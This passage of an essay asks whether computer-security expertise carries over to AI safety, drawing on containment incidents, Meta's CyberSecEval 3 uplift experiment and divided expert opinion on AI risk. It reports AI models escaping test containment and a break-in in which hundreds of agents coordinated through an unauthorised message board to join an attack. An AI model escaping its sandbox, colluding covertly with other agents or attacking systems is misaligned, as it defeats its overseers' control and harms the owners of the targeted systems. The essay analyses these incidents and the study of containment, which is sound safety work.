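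Anthropic attributed its cases to how the tests were set up, and in August it said it had halted external cyber evaluations. The incidents don't show that security professionals can't contain AI models, or that they lacked the security mindset when they needed it. Professionals of every kind make configuration mistakes, and nobody has published how many similar tests went well. There is also no comparison group. The models might have escaped far more often if machine-learning researchers had set up the same tests without help from security people. The firm that ran a test also may not have made the mistake, because the firm and the developer may each have set up part of the test.

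The incidents suggest that conventional containment may work less well on an agent with a goal than on ordinary malware. Security analysts have long run suspicious programs in isolated environments, but an ordinary malicious program tries only what its author wrote into it, so a small gap in the isolation may go unnoticed for years. An agent with a goal may try many things its testers never thought of, including using the gap. Coral's point about the one-kilobyte input applies here, with the model doing the searching.

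METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in found that about 1,200 supposedly separate agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Someone used to containing one program at a time might not have planned for that. A security specialist would still know to have people attack the test environment before putting a model inside it.

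### Has anyone compared them directly?

The best evidence would come from giving security practitioners and other people the same AI safety task and comparing their results. If such a study exists, it isn't easy to find.

The closest evidence on this question is probably an experiment by Meta, reported in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024). It used 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in attacking computer systems and half technical staff without that expertise. Each person did two hacking exercises, one alone and one with help from Meta's language model Llama 3 405B. Meta recorded how many phases each person completed and how fast. No novice finished every phase of either exercise, even with the model's help. The experts did about as well with the model as without it, completing 6% fewer phases with it.

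The experiment compared suitable groups, but its task measured whether a language model makes people better at hacking, not whether hackers are better than other people at finding faults in a language model. The same volunteers could have spent an afternoon looking for ways around the safeguards on an AI agent. Adding a third group, of machine-learning researchers, would have shown how much knowledge of the models matters. Yu's experiment had a suitable task but compared people by their computing background and knowledge of jailbreaking, not by their experience in security.

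### Do security experts agree about AI risk?

Without such an experiment, one indirect test is whether security experts reach similar conclusions about AI. If years in security gave people good judgement about AI risk, we might expect them to agree.

In May 2023 Schneier signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A few days later he explained on his blog that he didn't think AI would cause human extinction. He had taken the statement to mean that AI, like those other risks, deserves serious attention but not panic. By 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, he sounded more pessimistic about containment, although he and Raghavan still expected progress on genie-like behaviour.

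Dawn Song, a computer security professor at Berkeley, has given a stronger warning. With Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, she wrote in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) that without enough caution, people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who became known for identifying people in supposedly anonymous data, takes nearly the opposite view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he and Sayash Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discussed.

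Less famous security people are just as divided. elspood expects disaster by default, and Carlini thinks alignment may be harder than his own field's unsolved problem. In 2025, before the break-ins of 2026, Sinha and colleagues, several of whom work at a software security institute, wrote that misaligned systems "currently appear to pose very little risk", though they thought this could change as agents become more capable.

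This is fairly good evidence that a security career doesn't lead people to a single view of AI risk. It is much weaker evidence that security judgement doesn't transfer at all, because the experts largely agree on what to do about a system they don't trust. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend applying least privilege to AI systems. Sinha and colleagues want designs that don't depend on the model being secure, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says the same. The experts disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, how soon, and how much power companies will give it, which are things that defending networks doesn't teach anyone to forecast.

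Security people also disagree about their own field. Blaze and the locksmiths agreed on how master keys could fail but argued bitterly over whether to tell the public. AI researchers are at least as divided about AI risk, as the disagreement between Pope and Yudkowsky shows, but few people would conclude that AI researchers know nothing useful about AI.

Agreement wouldn't prove much either. If every prominent security expert thought AI was extremely dangerous, their judgement might be good, or they might all share the bias towards warning that lc attributed to the profession. The experts described here are also only a handful of people who chose to speak publicly. Researchers could survey ordinary practitioners, asking separately how easily somebody could defeat a given safeguard and how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. If the practitioners agreed only on the first question, their security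 experience would be a reason to trust them about safeguards, but not about the odds of disaster.
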